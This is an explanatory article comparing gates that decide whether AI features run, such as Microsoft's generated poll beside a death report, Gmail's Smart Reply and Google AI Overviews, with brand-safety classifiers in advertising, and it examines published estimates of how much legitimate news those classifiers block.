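# Deciding When an AI Feature Should Not Run: Abstention Gates and the Record of Brand-Safety Classifiers in Advertising

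## What is an abstention gate, and why compare it with advertising?

An abstention gate is a classifier or rule that decides whether an AI feature runs on a given input. That decision is separate from what the feature produces when it runs. Most of these features use a generative model to write or draw something, and many appear without anyone asking for them, such as the summary above search results, the digest of a phone's notifications, or a poll beside a news story. A company that ships such a feature has to decide where it should appear, and with millions of pages or messages a day, software makes most of those decisions.

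At the end of October 2023, Microsoft Start, a news aggregator that republishes other outlets' articles, carried a Guardian report about a woman found dead at a school in Australia. Next to the story, Microsoft's software placed a poll it had generated, which asked readers what they thought had caused her death. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023), readers attacked the Guardian and the article's author in the comments under the poll because they assumed the newspaper had put it there. Anna Bateson, the chief executive of the Guardian's parent company, wrote to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asking for a note on the poll and for Microsoft to take full responsibility for it. Search Engine Land reported that she accused Microsoft of upsetting the woman's family and of doing "significant reputational damage" to the paper and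 the journalist. The Guardian had already asked Microsoft to keep its experimental generative tools away from the journalism it licensed from the paper.

Microsoft replied that a poll "should not have appeared alongside an article of this nature". It was right to blame the poll's placement rather than its wording, since no rewording could have made it acceptable. The company then switched off its generated polls on all news articles, including stories about football transfers and the weather, where they had presumably done no harm. In its statement to Axios, Microsoft did not say whether a check had failed or had never existed.

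### A gate in working order

*Smart Reply* (2016), a Google paper on the Gmail feature that offered short ready-made answers to emails, describes such a check in unusual detail. The feature chose its replies from a fixed set, so it was hardly generative in today's sense, but its gate would suit a generative feature just as well. Every incoming email first went through this gate, called the triggering module. A small neural network computed a probability from the message's text, subject line and headers, along with social signals such as whether the sender was in the recipient's address book. If the probability was above a threshold, the system ran a larger, more computationally demanding model to rank possible replies. Otherwise, the user saw an ordinary email. The module let through about 11% of messages.

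It had to screen out promotional mail, automatic updates, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. The engineers stressed that this is a different job from finding a good reply. Their example is a newsletter containing the sentence "Where do you want to go today?" A model could propose several valid answers, but all would be useless because nobody replies to a newsletter.

They trained the module using emails that people had answered from a mobile device as positive examples, and it learned to estimate the chance of such an answer. It did this fairly well, with an AUC of 0.854, meaning that an answered message outscored one from the comparison group about 85% of the time. But the label records only whether someone replied. News of a death in the family often gets a quick reply from a phone, so by this label it is a good candidate for suggested replies, even cheerful ones, unless another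 rule filters it out. The paper lists sensitive topics among the things to filter but doesn't separately report how well the module filtered them.

### Refusals, moderation and wrong answers

Research on language models usually uses "abstention" in a slightly different sense. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the refusal to answer a query. The model may reply that it cannot assist, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing one, add a cautious disclaimer, or admit that it does not know. All of these are outputs of the feature, whereas a gate can stop the feature before it produces any. The difference matters most when the user did not ask for anything. A chatbot that declines a question has at least responded to someone who was waiting, but a notice beside the Guardian's story saying that no poll was available on this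 tragedy would have been nearly as bad as the poll.

A gate also differs from content moderation, in which a platform decides whether a user's post may stay up. The only question about the Guardian's article was what Microsoft should add to it. The article had nothing wrong with it, and nobody proposed removing it.

Errors in the answer are harder to distinguish from errors of the gate. Windows Central's *It's another AI failure for Microsoft News* describes an AI-written obituary, republished on Microsoft's MSN, that called a former basketball player who had just died "useless". Publishing an obituary was appropriate, and the fault was in the text. Google faced both kinds of error in May 2024, shortly after it released AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Some overviews drew on forum jokes, such as the advice to use glue to get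 cheese to stick to pizza. The question was reasonable, so Google repaired the answers by limiting how far they could rely on what forum users write. Another overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article, one of the few web pages on the subject. Google limited satire as a source and also added a gate, by building better detection of nonsensical queries that, in its words, "shouldn't show an AI Overview". It could reasonably have either answered the rocks question or withheld the overview, since a plain "none" would have served the user well enough.

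### Where a gate can sit

Smart Reply's module is an input gate, which decides from the request or page before the system generates anything. An output gate inspects the model's result and then decides whether to show it. Many products use both. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the OpenAI models it sells through Azure come with separate classification models that check the user's prompt and the model's completion for harmful content. Apple also checks both for developers who build on the language model in its phones and computers, according to its *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025). The output check is partly meant to catch harmful results from prompts written to get past the input check.

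Wen and colleagues give a formula that covers both positions. Let *x* be the input and *y* the draft response. Three scores between 0 and 1 feed the decision:

- *a*(*x*), how far the query can be answered at all;
- *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in its response;
- *h*, the fit with human values, which a designer can compute from the input alone, *h*(*x*), or from input and response together, *h*(*x*, *y*).

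If any score is 0, the system abstains. If all are 1, it answers. Otherwise, the designer picks a rule for combining them, often a threshold. An input gate can use only *a*(*x*) and *h*(*x*). It saves compute because a blocked input never reaches the main model, but it must rely on a prediction of what that model would have written. An output gate can check the actual draft, but only after the model has used the compute to generate it.

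A classifier that read only the draft of the Microsoft poll might well have passed it, because a question about the cause of a death contains no abusive or violent language. The poll was offensive because of the article it appeared with, so the check would have needed to read both. The survey concerns assistants that a user has already queried, so none of the three scores in the formula measures whether anyone wanted the feature on this page in the first place. Smart Reply's module estimated something close to that.

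Other gates work on coarser units than the single input. Google aims not to show AI Overviews on hard news topics, because freshness and factuality matter there. It still needs a classifier to recognise hard news queries, but that classifier doesn't have to judge whether a particular overview would be good. A gate can also depend on the class of user. *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Meta said in January 2026 it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until an updated version was ready. The halt applied to anyone who had given a minor's birthday and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology classified as teenagers. An adult misclassified as a teenager therefore can't talk to the characters about any subject.

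The coarsest gate is the off switch. Microsoft used it on its news polls. In July 2026 Meta used it on a feature of its new image generator, Muse Image, that by default let the tool draw on photos from any public Instagram account. Veiga (2026), in *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, reported that the feature had lasted less than a week. A Google Earth AI feature lasted a day, according to Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. People at the company, rather than a classifier, decide to withdraw the feature, and coverage, the share of inputs on which it may run, drops to zero. This is the only option left when a company has no finer gate that it trusts, or when people object to the feature itself, as they did with the Instagram photos.

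### What the user sees

When a gate blocks a feature, the user often sees nothing. Apple's engineers advise developers that if the user did not start the feature, the app can ignore the guardrail's error and leave the screen unchanged. If the user did start it, and especially if they are waiting, the app should explain that it cannot process the request. It can show a simple alert or suggest something else to try. Apple's Image Playground lets people undo the prompt that caused the problem. A third possibility is to fall back on a plainer feature. Teenagers using Meta's apps kept the ordinary AI assistant when they lost the AI characters, and someone whose search brings up no AI Overview still gets the search results.

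Staying silent is polite for a feature nobody requested, but it also hides the gate's mistakes, because few people will complain about a summary they never knew they might have had. Developers are better placed to notice. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a post on Apple's developer forum by a developer of the app one sec, describes a conversation feature built on Apple's model. The app helps people spend less time on social media, and many of its users struggle with their mental health, so it uses the model to check whether the user seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support. The developer writes that Apple's guardrails often block the model's answer in these conversations, so the app cannot tell that it should show the banner. The post gives no counts, but the failure is easy to explain. Words that signal distress can resemble the words a safety filter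 is meant to stop, and the gate then withholds help from the people who need it.

### Four outcomes

A gate either lets the feature run or stops it, and either decision can be right or wrong. The letters stand for the number of cases with each of these four outcomes.

| | The gate lets the feature run | The gate blocks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Running it would have been fine** | Correct run (A) | Over-blocking (B) |
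| **It should have been withheld** | Under-blocking (C) | Correct block (D) |

A "positive" here is a verdict to block, so over-blocking is a false positive and under-blocking is a false negative. Smart Reply's engineers used the opposite convention, so their "over-triggering" is under-blocking in this table. The one sec conversations belong in B and the Microsoft poll in C. The over-blocking rate, B/(A+B), is the share of harmless cases that the gate stops. The under-blocking rate, C/(C+D), is the share of bad cases that it lets through. Coverage, (A+C)/(A+B+C+D), is the share of all cases that it lets through.

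These measures can diverge. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 news articles are unfit for a poll, and that the gate misclassifies 10% of the unfit articles and 10% of the harmless ones. It blocks 45 of the 50 unfit articles, but also 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Coverage seems high at 86%, but about two-thirds of the 140 blocked articles were harmless. When unfit articles are rare, most of what even a fairly accurate gate blocks will be harmless.

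Wen and colleagues use five cells instead of four because they divide the answered questions into those the model got right and those it got wrong. Their measure of how often a system abstains when it should counts a wrong answer to an answerable question as a missed abstention. This is fair to an output gate, which can check the answer, but harsh on an input gate, which receives only the question. Anyone who reports an under-blocking rate has to say whether it includes these wrong answers.

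Companies tend to report on the left-hand column. Google wrote in 2024 that it had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries on which AI Overviews appeared. This rate covers only queries where the feature ran, so it cannot measure over-blocking. It also leaves out overviews that were wrong but broke no policy, which may well include the glue advice.

### Why advertising

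Advertising has used such gates for far longer, and on a very large scale. *Explaining brand safety* (Rijo, 2026) defines brand safety as the practice of keeping ads away from content that no mainstream advertiser wants to fund. Advertisers buy much of their space through automated auctions, on pages they never see, so classifiers rate the pages in advance and the buying software does not bid on those with bad ratings. The rating affects only whether an ad runs on a page, not what the ad looks like, and Microsoft's poll raised the same question of whether to run at all. The practice took hold in 2017, when the Times of London reported that big brands' ads were running beside extremist videos on YouTube and more than 250 advertisers suspended their spending, so there are years of errors to study. Those errors largely hurt publishers, who neither chose the classifier nor set its threshold.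 When an advertiser's software wrongly rejects a news page, the advertiser can spend the money elsewhere, but the publisher loses the sale. The Guardian was in much the same position when readers blamed it for Microsoft's poll. The parallel is weaker for over-blocking, because a publisher loses income when a gate wrongly withholds an ad but may lose nothing when a search engine wrongly withholds a summary, and might even gain a visitor.

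## How does a brand-safety classifier decide that an ad should not run?

Suppose a newspaper publishes a report of an earthquake. Each time a reader opens the page, an exchange auctions its ad slot. The exchange sends a bid request, which describes the slot and should include the page's address, to demand-side platforms (DSPs), the systems that buy space for advertisers. Each DSP bids or declines. Some decline because of ratings from verification vendors, chiefly DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS).

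### Scoring the page in advance

Bidders on Google's exchange typically have between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds to respond, including network time, according to Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering*. A company that supplies page categories to Xandr, Microsoft's exchange, gets only 10 milliseconds, according to Microsoft's *Real time integrations (contextual data providers)*. That is enough time to look up an answer but hardly enough to fetch and analyse a news article, so vendors generally do that work beforehand.

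*Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The vendor collects the page's text and metadata, such as the title. It then uses language models and some fixed rules to assign a risk level in each of several categories, such as violence, adult content or drugs, and stores the result on its servers. According to *Pre-bid Programmatic Advertising*, a guide by the ratings vendor Peer39, the DSP usually keeps its own copy of these ratings, filed by page address or by whole site, and checks it when a bid request comes in. Peer39 discards each rating within 24 hours because articles change.

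The buyer receives a very short answer. In Microsoft's documentation, the sample answer for a blog post about auction technology consists of six codes. Three concern brand safety, including one that marks the page as safe, and three give the page's topics. The answer doesn't show how confident the model was or which passage led to the rating.

For the earthquake report, the stored score might be "news" plus a medium risk for death and injury. If an advertiser excludes that level of risk, its DSP can return an empty bid, and the auction continues without that advertiser. Google says all this takes around 100 milliseconds. Rijo points out that no standard field in a bid request carries a safety score, so the decision stays inside the DSP and the newspaper doesn't find out why the bid was missing.

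### Pages with no score

At nine o'clock, though, the earthquake report may have no score, because no vendor has crawled it yet. Google's DSP, Display & Video 360, sends an unfamiliar address to IAS, which typically returns a rating within 24 hours. Until then, Display & Video 360 doesn't bid on the page for advertisers that rely on IAS ratings, according to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*. So even an advertiser that objects only to alcohol misses the earthquake report and every other new page that is still unrated.

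Other systems let the buyer choose whether ads can run on unscored pages. Basis' *Brand Protection (Tactic Editor)*, the manual for another DSP, describes two kinds of list. A "Safe From" list contains pages that a vendor has checked and found free of some topic, and the DSP bids only on those. A "Negative" list contains pages on which the vendor has found the topic, and the DSP bids on everything else. An unscored page is on neither list, so using a "Safe From" list blocks it, while using a "Negative" list lets the ad run.

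This choice matters a great deal for news because the readers come early. In Peer39's example, 41% of the bid requests came in the first hour. Peer39 sells fast classification and chose the example, but a breaking story could easily follow that pattern. If the score took a day to arrive, an advertiser with a "Safe From" list would miss at least 41% of the auctions even if the article was harmless, while one with a "Negative" list could have its ad shown during that first hour even if the article was unsafe.

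Faster scoring would shrink the problem. Peer39 now advertises that it rates new pages within minutes of publication. Publishers can also scan their own articles sooner than an outside vendor can. According to DPG Media's *Brand Suitability Controls*, the Belgian and Dutch news group scans every article before publication and lets advertisers exclude categories for free.

Some requests don't identify the page. McLaughlin (2020), then DoubleVerify's chief operating officer, reported in *Brand Suitability* that more than a third of automated auctions on article pages at the 100 largest American news publishers passed on only the site's name. A DSP can then use a rating for the whole site, if it has one, but that rating has to cover both an earthquake report and a crossword. Basis warns its customers that many reputable sites and exchanges don't supply full addresses, and that a campaign with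 brand protection switched on "will not bid on most impressions" (an impression is a single showing of an ad).

### Blocking after the auction

If a DSP has no score for the earthquake report but bids anyway and wins, a second check can still stop the ad. The advertiser's ad server wraps the ad in a vendor's script, which runs on the reader's device just before the ad appears. McLaughlin explains that the script can inspect the page and the device directly instead of relying on information from the exchange. If the page fails the advertiser's standards, the script blocks the ad.

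DoubleVerify then tries to return the slot to the publisher for a replacement ad. If it can't, it fills the space with a picture of clouds. Google's ad server instead sends a transparent pixel, so the reader sees nothing, but the advertiser still owes a serving fee for the blocked ad, according to Google's *Brand Controls and verification*. A script can also run in monitoring mode, in which it records what surrounded the ad but doesn't block it, according to PPC Land, the trade site that Rijo founded. A vendor's script on a page therefore doesn't prove that anyone set it to block ads.

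Both checks resemble the input gates described earlier because they evaluate the page rather than the ad, but the later check has better information. A DSP that declines to bid spends nothing on the slot, whereas if the ad is blocked after the auction, the slot has been sold but the ad doesn't run. McLaughlin writes that whether the publisher gets paid in that case depends on the contracts.

Mondelēz, the snack company, used to pay for such blocks. AdExchanger (2019) reported that DoubleVerify's scripts blocked an average of 11% of its impressions, about 275,000 per campaign, and that the company did not get the money back. After it began filtering before the bid, the rate fell to about 4%, which saved an estimated $250,000 in part of a year. The lower rate doesn't show that its software was rejecting fewer news pages, because the DSP was presumably declining many of the same pages before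 bidding, and skipped auctions aren't counted as blocked impressions. The post-bid block rate therefore misses most over-blocking.

The scripts can cost publishers money even when they let the ad through. In 2019, the AOP, a trade group for online publishers, commissioned a study of 128 campaigns on 11 websites, Netimperative reported. The median gap between the ads a publisher served and the ads the advertiser counted was 8.4% when a keyword-blocking script was present, compared with 3.4% without one, according to Digiday. Blocking that the publisher couldn't see probably explains some of that gap, but the scripts also slow ads down, and agencies may refuse to pay for an ad that loaded too late. The campaigns with scripts may also have differed in other ways.

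Vendors recommend using both checks with the same settings. In an example from DoubleVerify, an advertiser has agreed to buy space directly from a news publisher, and an earthquake happens mid-campaign. Without a pre-bid filter, the DSP keeps buying slots on the disaster coverage and the homepage, and the script keeps blocking the ads. DoubleVerify suggests that advertisers consider exempting the homepage, and says that such exemptions raised the number of ads delivered on one publisher's site by more than 2,000%. The percentage is so large partly because delivery there had been low, but it suggests that the old settings had been rejecting nearly everything.

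### Keyword lists and page ratings

The older kind of tool is the keyword blocklist, which bars an ad from any page containing a listed word. The software searches the page's address or text for each word without interpreting the article. This appeals to buyers because they can read the list and add a word within minutes of a disaster.

The results depend heavily on how the software matches words. Around the end of 2019, the magazine publisher Hearst checked what its vendor had blocked, according to Digiday's *Keyword block lists still cause headaches for publishers*. The vendor had blocked every article featuring Meghan Markle, the Duchess of Sussex, for the word "sex", presumably because the software had found it inside "Sussex". In another case, the software combined "makeup" in an article's address with a 47 in its ID number and matched them to AK-47. Matching only whole words would have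 prevented both mistakes. Peer39 recommends this, and warns against reducing words to their stems, which can turn "organisms" into "organ". But whole-word matching doesn't help when a football report uses the word "shoot" to describe an attempt at goal.

Newer tools use machine learning to rate the page as a whole. They take in the surrounding words, so in principle they can tell a football match from a gunfight, and some also analyse images, video and sound. Adalytics' *“AI” brand safety technology* reports that IAS promotes its product as a way to "go beyond keyword blocklists". Even so, leading vendors often disagree about the same news article.

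Advertisers still use keyword blocklists alongside the newer tools. DoubleVerify applies an advertiser's blocklist and its own category ratings both before and after the auction, and it advertises how quickly new keywords reach the DSP when news breaks. A buyer who added "earthquake" on the morning of the earthquake would no longer bid on the newspaper's report, however accurately the model had classified it.

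Google's *Brand safety targeting* describes three controls that an advertiser could combine in Google's DSP: a label for how mature an audience the content suits, sensitive categories to exclude, and an outside vendor's settings. PPC Land reported in September 2026 that Google would withdraw the label exclusions and most of the category exclusions from the DSP's programming interface and data files on October 1, and direct buyers to other controls that don't match them exactly.

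Whatever the menu looks like, the combined rule usually has the same form. Let *r*<sub>c</sub>(*p*) be the risk level of page *p* in category *c*, and *t*<sub>c</sub> the highest level that the advertiser accepts there. The DSP bids only if:

- *r*<sub>c</sub>(*p*) ≤ *t*<sub>c</sub> for every category *c*;
- no word on the advertiser's blocklist appears in *p*;
- *p* has a score, or the advertiser accepts pages without one.

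A single failure loses the bid, so each extra layer can only remove pages, unless there is an exemption like the one for the homepage. If five layers each wrongly rejected 3% of harmless pages, independently of one another, together they would reject about 14%. Real layers make some of the same mistakes, so the total would be lower, but an advertiser that adds a layer for reassurance will still tend to lose some harmless pages.

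A rule that is set up wrongly can also block too little. Basis lets buyers join their exclusions with AND or OR. According to its manual, a buyer who excludes alcohol OR crime will block only pages that contain both, and will keep bidding on pages that contain just one. The rule causes this under-blocking, and the classifier may have rated every page correctly.

### The floor and the tiers

The risk levels themselves follow a grid. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* provided the best-known version in 2020. GARM, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, was an industry body that brought together advertisers, agencies and platforms, and it closed in 2024, though vendors still use its grid. At the bottom is a floor of content unfit for any advertising. Above it are three tiers of sensitive content that an advertiser may accept or refuse, a choice that the industry calls brand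 suitability. For the category "death, injury or military conflict", the framework's levels look like this:

| Level | Examples from the framework |
|---|---|
| Floor | Incitement to violence; murder; graphic depictions of wilful harm; live footage or photos of military actions, genocide or other war crimes |
| High risk | Depictions of death or injury; insensitive treatment of conflict; glamorised military action |
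| Medium risk | Death or conflict dramatised as entertainment; breaking news and opinion pieces |
| Low risk | Educational or scientific treatment; news features |

The earthquake report belongs in the medium tier, along with war films. A feature a month later about how the town was rebuilding would be low risk. In 11 of the framework's 12 categories, breaking news and opinion are medium risk and news features are low risk. The framework reserves the floor mostly for content that promotes or revels in harm, which newspapers seldom publish even when most of their reporting is about harm. DPG Media offers advertisers only the low and medium tiers because it considers nothing it publishes to be high risk.

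One awkward exception is the floor's entry for photos of military actions, which, read literally, covers a good deal of ordinary war reporting. A classifier that applied it strictly would keep ads off some of a newspaper's most serious journalism.

The tiers exist because advertisers differ. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining brand suitability*, notes that a page a toy maker would avoid may suit a video game publisher. He also imagines an airline that refuses high and medium risk in the death and injury category, to avoid crash footage while still accepting features about aviation safety. This is sensible for the airline, but the medium tier also contains the earthquake and breaking news of any other death, so the airline gives up all of that coverage to avoid a few stories about planes.

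More detailed settings help somewhat. DoubleVerify introduced 89 of them in 2021, though few media buyers probably work through them all. Choosing a risk tier is at least better than blocking the whole subject. According to MediaPost, early research by Peer39, which sells such a setting, found that buyers who accepted medium-risk coverage of death, rather than blocking anything about crime and death, could reach 18.7% more news inventory.

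### Why advertisers err towards blocking

Much of this caution stems from the YouTube boycott of 2017. That February, The Times (2017) reported that an ad for a new Mercedes had appeared on a YouTube video showing the flag of Isis, and that one for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, had appeared on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group. Mercedes, which already had blocklists, responded by asking its agencies to review them and update them if necessary.

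In March, after further reports, the British government suspended its advertising on YouTube. Google said that ads ran against content that broke its rules in "a very small percentage of cases", according to Reuters' *British Government Halts YouTube Ads After Some Appear Next to Extremist Videos* (2017). This may well have been true, but it didn't reassure advertisers. Four days later Google's chief business officer, Schindler, apologised in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (2017) and announced a stricter default, under which ads would avoid "potentially objectionable" content unless the advertiser chose otherwise. AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson still suspended their YouTube advertising within two days, according to Reuters' *Johnson & Johnson Will Also Remove Ads on YouTube* (2017).

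When a classifier failed to block an ad, a reporter could photograph the result and print it next to the advertiser's name. A wrong block left only a different ad or an empty space, on a page that the advertiser's staff would probably never open. Bedir Aydemir of News UK, which publishes the Times, told Digiday that "no marketer or agency has got sacked for blocking too many words", whereas an ad on dodgy content could get someone fired. He was speaking for a publisher with money at stake, but the incentive he described is plausible. Publishers had a reason to complain about wrong blocks, but they mostly couldn't see what they were losing. Hearst had to ask its vendors for lists of the articles they had blocked.

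## How much legitimate news was blocked, and what did it cost?

In 2024 Jana Meron, who ran revenue operations at the Washington Post, said that advertisers had blocked more than 40% of the paper's ad space during certain periods that year, according to AdExchanger's *Readers are flocking to political news says WaPo*. A few months later the paper's chief advertising officer, Johanna Mayer-Jones, said that 40% of its material "is deemed unsafe at any given time", as VideoAge International reported. Meron was describing what advertisers did and Mayer-Jones how software rated the articles, and neither figure shows how much money the paper lost.

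Arguments about blocked news tend to run together four quantities:

- pages labelled: those that a vendor's software or a keyword list marks as risky;
- pages acted on: those that an advertiser's settings actually exclude;
- bids lost: the offers that those advertisers would otherwise have made;
- revenue lost: the gap between what the publisher earned and what it would have earned without the blocking.

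The share of bids a newspaper loses can differ a great deal from the share of income it loses. Suppose three advertisers would pay $6, $5 and $2 per thousand showings of an ad on a report of an earthquake, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The newspaper earns $5. If the $6 bidder's settings exclude the page, the $5 bidder wins and pays $2, so the newspaper loses 60% of its income from the slot. If the $2 bidder's settings exclude the page instead, the newspaper still earns $5.

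### CHEQ's 57%

The best-known estimate comes from *How Keyword Blacklists Are Killing Reach and Monetization* (2019), by the verification company CHEQ. On 18 July 2019, CHEQ took the first 15 positive or uncontroversial articles from each of 15 leading sites, including CNN, the Guardian and the New York Times, and checked them against a list of 2,000 keywords that it had procured and considered typical. The list flagged 57% of the 225 articles, from 27% on one site to 73% on two others.

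The word "dead" accounted for the most flagged articles, 14, including one reporting that the backer of a Woodstock anniversary festival had declared the event dead. A 1,700-word sports story was flagged because it mentioned that a player had once hurt his ankle. The Financial Times marked 50 years since the moon landing with a speech in which President Kennedy vowed to keep weapons out of space, and the list flagged it for "weapons". The list also flagged 73% of a separate batch of 30 harmless articles from two gay news sites, Advocate and PinkNews, often for words such as "lesbian".

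CHEQ picked only articles that it considered harmless, so its 57% is an over-blocking rate, B/(A+B) in the earlier table. That rate depends on CHEQ's judgment of what was harmless and on its decision to search the full text of each article. DoubleVerify says that it matches keywords only in a page's address, according to AdExchanger's *Forget the FUD now DoubleVerify wants advertisers to get back*. A single mention of an ankle injury in a 1,700-word article would rarely appear in the address, so 57% is probably too high for DoubleVerify's clients, though it may be about right where a vendor searches the text. The test involved no advertisers or auctions, and measured only the share of pages that one list would have labelled.

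CHEQ also sold AI-based verification as an alternative to keyword lists, and its study ends by recommending AI that can judge content "with a human degree of accuracy". The examples are still absurd, but CHEQ had a clear commercial reason to choose a study design that made keyword lists look bad.

### The $2.8 billion

Later that year CHEQ turned the 57% into money. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019), which it commissioned and carried out with the business school of the University of Baltimore, put the annual loss to American news publishers at $2.8 billion. The stated method multiplies three shares. About 40% of news inventory is safe, keyword lists wrongly block 57% of that, and lists govern 80% of the ads. With *R* as a country's online advertising revenue for news:

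Loss = *R* × 0.40 × 0.57 × 0.80 ≈ 0.18 × *R*

CHEQ's published losses are larger than this in all four countries that it covered.

| Country | Revenue base | Published loss | Stated formula | Formula without the 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $12 billion | $2.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| United Kingdom | $989 million | $220 million | $180 million | $225 million |
| Japan | $431.5 million | $98 million | $79 million | $98 million |
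| Australia | $382 million | $84 million | $70 million | $87 million |

The published losses come to 22% or 23% of revenue, which is roughly what the formula gives without the 80%. A more charitable explanation is that the $12 billion is what publishers had left after losing 18% of their potential income, which would make the loss about $2.7 billion. That calculation would be defensible, but CHEQ describes a plain percentage of revenue.

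A bigger problem is that the $12 billion revenue base includes $6.6 billion of digital advertising in consumer magazines and only $5.4 billion in newspapers. Magazines lose ads to keyword lists too, as Hearst found with the Duchess of Sussex, but most people who read that "news publishers" lost $2.8 billion won't assume that includes fashion magazines. For newspapers alone, the stated formula gives a loss of about $1 billion.

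The model also counts a blocked page as worth nothing, which is correct only if every other advertiser covered by a list rejects the article too and nobody else buys the slot. It weights all articles equally, however many people read them. The researchers don't explain in CHEQ's methodology how they arrived at the 40% or the 80%.

In the same report, Guthrie Collin, the chief analytics officer of Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, said that a standard list blocks ads on up to 20% of its content. That is hard to reconcile with the model, which implies that lists wrongly flag 23% of all content (57% of 40%), in addition to any pages they flag correctly. A business newspaper may print fewer of the listed words than other papers do, but Collin could examine actual pages.

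People have continued to cite these estimates despite their problems. During the pandemic, IAB UK's *Trusted news needs you* rounded the British loss up to £170 million and presented it as a University of Baltimore finding, without mentioning CHEQ. Smith and colleagues cite the $2.8 billion as an industry estimate. In 2026 a Reuters executive used the $2.8 billion as a starting point and suspected that today's loss would be higher, and the trade press credited the figure to Stagwell, a marketing company that had nothing to do with it.

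### Labels in the page code

Many news pages request a brand-safety vendor's rating as they load, and the rating stays in the page's code, where anyone can read it with a browser's developer tools. Adalytics, an advertising research firm, collected these ratings from public web archives for *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* (updated February 2021). It found unsafe labels on about 21% of the Economist's articles, 30% of the New York Times', 43% of the Wall Street Journal's and 53% of Vice's.

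These are shares of all articles, including some that a cautious advertiser could reasonably avoid, so they aren't comparable to CHEQ's 57%, which covers only harmless ones. They also can't be used to rank the four outlets, because the outlets' articles weren't labeled the same way. The Economist's labels came from Moat, a vendor then owned by Oracle, which labeled each page either safe or unsafe. The New York Times used Grapeshot, another Oracle product, which assigned categories, and Adalytics counted an article as unsafe if it had any category such as crime or death and injury. On the Wall Street Journal's site, which used two vendors, Moat and Comscore agreed on only 58.7% of 25,730 articles, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

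By Grapeshot's labels, about 70% of New York Times articles were not unsafe, but CHEQ's loss model assumed that only 40% of news inventory was safe. Using 70% in CHEQ's formula would raise the estimated loss to 32% of revenue. The model's errors therefore don't all exaggerate the loss, and the weakness of the published figure is not enough reason to assume that the true one is lower.

Within each publication, unsafe labels varied by subject. Moat marked as unsafe 77% of the Economist's obituaries and half of its Middle East and Africa coverage, but none of its cartoons. For *Which journalists write the most ‘unsafe’ articles?*, Adalytics collected 332,710 New York Times articles from 2015 to 2020 and found unsafe labels on 79.3% of obituaries and 53.2% of the World section. It also found them on more than 96% of articles by Ali Winston, who covered the New York police, and on 305 of 504 by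 Nicholas Kristof, who has won two Pulitzer Prizes.

Labeling an obituary as content about death and injury isn't exactly a mistake, but the label is a doubtful reason to keep ads away from a retired botanist's obituary. Other labels are harder to defend. Katherine Clarke covers residential property for the Wall Street Journal, and Comscore's software rated 74 of her 132 articles unsafe.

Adalytics has good evidence that vendors labelled these pages but much weaker evidence that advertisers acted on the labels. It found some labels in the requests that pages sent to Google's ad server, so the software that places ads had access to them. It also found strings containing company names, which it interpreted as those companies' own blocklists. One of them, "neg_mastercard", appeared on more than 10,000 of 22,722 New York Times articles. IAS replied that the data described as advertiser keyword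 blocklists were "in fact, not advertiser keyword blocklists". IAS was in a position to explain the strings from Admantx, a company it had bought in 2019, but the Mastercard string came from Oracle's Grapeshot. In its reply, IAS also didn't dispute the labels from Oracle and Comscore that marked pages as unsafe. Still, Adalytics had already conceded that it was guessing what the strings meant.

The firm had no page-view or revenue figures from any publisher and said it could not assess the effect on revenue. Its commercial interest was weaker than CHEQ's because it sold no rival classifier, but it did invite publishers and advertisers to contact it about an analysis of their own operations.

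### Keyword lists against a newer classifier

Vendors themselves have since turned against keyword lists. AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories* describes a joint test that Reuters and IAS published in April 2026. IAS took the Reuters pages that Context Control, its newer page-rating tool, had cleared as low or medium risk, and checked how many would have triggered a typical keyword list. In the news section, 54% would have. One lifestyle article, about filming "The Devil Wears Prada 2", had the word "shot" in its web address.

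The 54% is an over-blocking rate, like CHEQ's 57%, but it does little to confirm that figure because the test counted a page as suitable if IAS's own software, Context Control, cleared it. IAS wants advertisers to buy that software in place of keyword lists. The test therefore measured how often the results of the two products differed. Context Control is very probably right about the film, but the companies didn't report having people read the articles, so any unsuitable page it cleared would count as a mistake by the keyword list.

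Integral Ad Science also estimates that removing just seven common keywords and relying on Context Control instead would cut blocked content by 58%. The French version of the page, Integral Ad Science's *+58 % de contenu supplémentaire accessible en remplaçant les listes de mots-clés*, gives 58% as the increase in accessible content, which is a different quantity. If lists block 54% of suitable pages, cutting that by 58% would leave about 23% blocked and make 68% more content accessible, so at least one of the two descriptions must be imprecise.

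IAS ran no live campaigns, so this test again covers only pages that a list would flag. For the lifestyle section, IAS also measured ad impressions. The list flagged only 4.27% of suitable addresses, but these accounted for 13.5% of the section's impressions. A few popular articles can evidently carry more ads than hundreds that hardly anyone opens. Digiday reported the opposite pattern at the British newspaper group Reach, which found that "Manchester", "shot" or "strip" appeared in 15% of the 3,000 articles it published one January day but in only 8% of the articles people read that day. The share of pages flagged is therefore a poor guide to the share of ads affected, and one can't tell in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

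IAS told AdExchanger that keywords alone block just 0.25% of the impressions on its platform. In the same article, Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital, said that advertisers seem to use extensive keyword lists "in the majority of cases". Both could be right, because IAS measures ads on all kinds of sites, most of which carry no news. Its figure also leaves out pages that failed a second check as well, and presumably auctions in which the buyer's software saw the keyword and didn't bid.

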